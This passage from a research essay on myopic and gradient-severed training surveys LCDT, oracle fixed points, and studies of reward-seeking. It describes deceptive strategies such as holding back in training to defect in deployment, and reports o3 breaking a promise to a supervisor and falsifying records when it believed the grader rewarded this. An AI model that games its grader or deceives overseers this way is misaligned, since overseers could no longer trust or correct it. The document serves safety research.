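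The researcher Abram Demski concluded that "myopic" is a useful label only for training in which small errors in the score can't cause huge errors in outcomes. A learner that copies a far-sighted learner one step at a time is myopic by the usual definition but no safer than the one it copies.

The MONA experiments support Demski's version. When a frozen model's final score supplied the approval, the hack returned even though each update still used the score for a single step. Ngo's equivalence doesn't remove the protection of an overseer's foresight, since a reward calculated from the overseer's approval contains nothing the overseer failed to foresee. But the equivalence gives good reason to doubt that a model trained this way will think only one step ahead.

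Training on foresight might even encourage long-range aims. Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short, as long as they are meant to induce long-term optimisation. MONA's approval signal encourages long-term optimisation in this way.

### Short-sighted agents that act as if they weren't

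Even a model that cares only about its present reward may not behave myopically. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and costs it 10 in the next. An agent interested only in the current episode should press it. They describe several lines of reasoning that could lead it not to:

| What the agent considers | Why it might not press |
|---|---|
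| Earlier versions of itself reason in the same way | If it presses, they probably pressed too, so it expects $1 - 10 = -9$. If it refrains, it expects 0. |
| It doesn't know which episode it is in, and the penalty falls on every episode after the thousandth | Pressing has a negative expected value if the chance of being in one of those episodes is above 10%. |
| It has a short-sighted goal other than reward | The goal might simply be not to press the button. |

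The first kind of reasoning resembles that of a player who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, expecting a good predictor to have foreseen that choice. The agent treats its choice as evidence about what earlier versions of itself did, though it doesn't believe it can change the past.

Not pressing the button represents deception, in which a model gives up something during training to gain more after deployment. A model unsure whether it is still in training might likewise behave well because misbehaving could keep it from being deployed.

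Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of choosing that ignores such considerations. An agent using it would always defect against copies of itself and would never be unsure which copy it was. One commenter was uneasy about relying on AI systems to stay dumb in some ways while they overtook people in others, and compared this to holding a crocodile's jaws shut. Another commenter later argued that policy-gradient training already teaches reward-seeking agents to defect if it includes suitable situations. Selection among whole policies, as in population-based training, could teach them to cooperate instead.

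### What an oracle's data leave open

A forecaster trained only on historical data never encounters a case in which its forecast affects the outcome. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Treutlein and Hudson argue that such training therefore doesn't settle how the forecaster will behave once people listen to it. Several policies could have the same training loss and still give different answers about the newspaper's bank:

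| Policy | What it does when asked about a bank run |
|---|---|
| Forecast a world in which nobody hears the forecast | Announces the risk in that world, say 20% |
| Report a probability that will be accurate once announced | Announces 10%, 60% or 90%, with no preference among them |
| Maximise the expected score | Announces 100% |
| Maximise the score in hindsight | Also uses later answers to make its earlier forecast come true |

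There is some reason to expect honest reporting. A policy that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out which announcement would score best. The second step gains nothing in training, so a simpler model would leave it out. This argument supports the first two policies over the others but doesn't show which of the two a model will learn. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that an oracle blind to all of its influence is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make it more likely.

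Scientist AI faces this problem too, because its training data are fixed. Its designers respond partly by having the Predictor answer explicit questions about announced forecasts, and partly by arguing that dangerous Predictors are rare.

Demski calls a system a partial agent if it optimises through some effects of its outputs and ignores others. A forecaster of this kind improves its accuracy by fitting its forecasts to the world, not by influencing the world so that they come true. Demski pointed out that this boundary can be hard to maintain. Suppose a person often does whatever a system predicts they will do. Each prediction makes the person's behaviour a little more regular, the system learns the new pattern, and they approach a fixed point without either aiming for it. If the system learns to anticipate this process, it can immediately predict something near the fixed point.

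The startup's forecaster took many rounds to get from 0 to 0.75. A model that understood the pattern could announce 0.75 in the first round. This would be harmless for the startup, because it has only one fixed point. But for the bank, such a model's reasoning would determine which fixed point it announced. A stop-gradient in the training code does not affect reasoning the model does while answering.

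### An agent that assumes it can't influence anyone

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, described what a model would have to compute in order to ignore its influence on other people. Their starting point is causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects. Lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, adds the assumption that the agent's action can't affect the decisions of any other agent, or the agent's own later decisions. It works as follows:

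1. The agent starts with a causal model of the world in which each agent's decisions carry a label.
2. In every path from its present action to another decision, it cuts the last link.
3. It predicts each of those decisions by averaging over the actions it might have taken, using a fixed prior.
4. It chooses the best action in the edited model.

If $h$ is a human's decision and $P(a')$ is the agent's prior for its own action, the agent predicts

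$$P(h) = \sum_{a'} P(a')\,P(h \mid a'),$$

whatever it actually does. Suppose somebody opens a door 95% of the time when a robot asks and 5% of the time when it doesn't, and the robot's prior chance of asking is one half. The robot then expects the door to open half the time whether it asks or not. Taylor's formula for ignoring a channel works in nearly the same way, with the channel here being other agents' decisions.

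The edited model exists only while the agent makes a decision. It can still learn from experience that asking opens doors.

In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent earns points for matching a human's choices over many rounds. If it gets every early round wrong, the human copies it in the last round, which guarantees a large final reward. An agent using causal decision theory gets the early rounds wrong to secure that reward, but an agent using LCDT matches the human from the start because it assumes that its early choices can't affect the human's last one.

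Another problem models deception directly. An agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. Defecting earns 1 point in training, where it ends the game, and 4 points in deployment. If one training stage is followed by one deployment stage, always defecting earns 1 point, while defecting with probability 5/8 earns 1.56 on average, because the agent sometimes reaches deployment and defects there. An LCDT agent always defects. It assumes that nothing it does in training affects the overseer, so it considers only the deployment stage, where defecting is best. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because overseers can then discover the agent's bad intentions during training.

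LCDT makes an agent far less capable. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask for help, and if a human supplies its reward, it is indifferent among all its actions. A recommender using LCDT would rate every article equally, because clicking is the reader's decision. Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose using LCDT mainly to simulate other systems, such as an imagined person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

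The rule also doesn't prevent some kinds of harm. An LCDT agent may still follow long-term plans that don't involve influencing anyone's decisions. For example, it might start building a factory if its prior implies that its later self will continue the work. It could also rewire two buttons so that each does the other's job. The person would still press the same button, but it would have the effect the agent preferred.

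Joe Collman, a commenter on the proposal, showed that the agent's beliefs can become incoherent. In his example, the agent is deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying, and its prior chance of burning it is 10%. Burning the kite would stop the person from moving it left or right. But the agent has to assume that its action leaves the person's decision unchanged, so if it burns the kite, it must also believe that the person is probably still flying it. Koen Holtman pictured the person miming with an invisible kite, and noted that a causal model would still compute a score for this world. But the resulting decision might be bad.

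Hubinger accepted the incoherence because it appears only when the agent makes a decision and wouldn't stop the agent from simulating other systems. Accepting it is reasonable for a simulator but much less so for an agent acting among people. Collman suggested that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes its future self will produce the same outputs whether or not it is deleted.

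Nobody has a method for training a model to follow the rule. Rewarding good outputs isn't enough, since other ways of deciding can lead to the same outputs. The model would also have to label every agent, and the guarantee disappears if it represents a human as a collection of parts that don't count as agents. Shimi and Hubinger suggest building the rule on top of a learned model of the world, or checking whether a finished system follows it, but both remain ideas. Hubinger later doubted that a final solution would look much like LCDT, because the concept of an agent takes so much information to specify.

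### Blocking credit inside a language model

Researchers can use language models to test how much preparation for the future remains when training gives no credit for it. A model processes text token by token and can use its internal results from earlier positions at later ones. Ordinary training passes gradients back along these connections, so computation at an early token gets credit for making later tokens easier to predict.

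In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) blocked those gradients, so that training adjusted the computation at each position only to predict the next token. They wanted to distinguish two explanations for why early computation helps later. Under "pre-caching", the model does extra work now because it will be useful later. Under "breadcrumbs", the work that best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones.

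"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" reports clear evidence of pre-caching, in which a model computes information that is useful only for later tokens, on an artificial task designed to reward it. On ordinary text, models performed only slightly worse when training blocked the gradients that flow from later tokens' losses to earlier computation. This suggests that most of the benefit to later tokens comes from breadcrumbs, which are features the model computes to predict the next token that also help with later ones. Pre-caching became more important in larger models.

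The experiment directly measures how much one kind of severing reduces performance, and the reduction seems likely to grow with scale. It also shows that a model can carry useful information forward even when training gives it no credit for doing so. But it doesn't test whether a model would try to influence its later inputs, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) later found explicit planning in a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, its internal activity represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in a different rhyme. This shows that language models can plan, but not that a severed model would, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was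 trained without blocked gradients.

### Models that aim at the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests models for one unintended aim, which is to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model with this aim behaves exactly like one that serves the developers. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

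Researchers trained two copies of each model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should write code in different styles. The documents had to describe the users' preference too, because a model might otherwise have inferred that users shared the grader's.

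The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

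They then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
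|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A test in which the model could falsify records showed a similar pattern. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This single attempt, made during a training course, can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect doesn't follow from every run of reinforcement learning.

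None of these models had severed training, so the results don't show whether severing works. They show that training can produce an aim its designers never specified, and they suggest how a severed model might fail. A model that pursues its reward would have no reason to influence the world while it believed that doing so brought no reward. If it came to believe that developers choose among forecasters by their public accuracy, it might start making its forecasts come true, even if no update had ever rewarded this. How well severing worked would then depend on what the model believed about its grader, and the late version of o3 changed its behaviour drastically when its beliefs about its grader changed.

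Reward-seeking may also make a model harder to correct. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of questions that followed the study, the case for this is strongest when a model pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. For such a model, severing could remove the immediate reward for manipulation but leave the later aim intact.

### Which traits spread

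Researchers have begun to study why training makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that spread a trait during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reward-seeking, and offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

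If the hypothesis is right, it also applies to severed training, which still uses a score. A developer who applied MONA to thousands of different tasks would reward any general habit of working out what overseers approve of. Ordinary training also rewards this habit, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect severing to reduce the effect.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation from evolutionary biology on language models. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how the trait correlates with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself as it is passed on. In an invented example, 20% of a model's answers have some trait and receive an average reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.5. If training copied answers in proportion to their reward, the share with the trait would rise to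 $0.14/0.54$, or about 26%. This would happen even if the trait only accompanied whatever caused the higher reward and contributed nothing to it.

To isolate selection, the experiment measured features of a model's activity at its twelfth layer and trained only the later layers, on school mathematics problems. Training therefore couldn't change the measured features of a given text, but it could change how common those features were in the texts the model wrote. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common over 20 updates, although the size and course of the change varied.

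Severing removes the part of this correlation that comes from a trait's own effects on later inputs. A recommender no longer scores better by making its readers more predictable. But if the habits that make readers predictable also attract clicks today, they can still spread, which is the problem Armstrong and Gorman's mace illustrates. The mathematics experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because it tracked features without identifying what they meant, and none of them had to resemble an aim.
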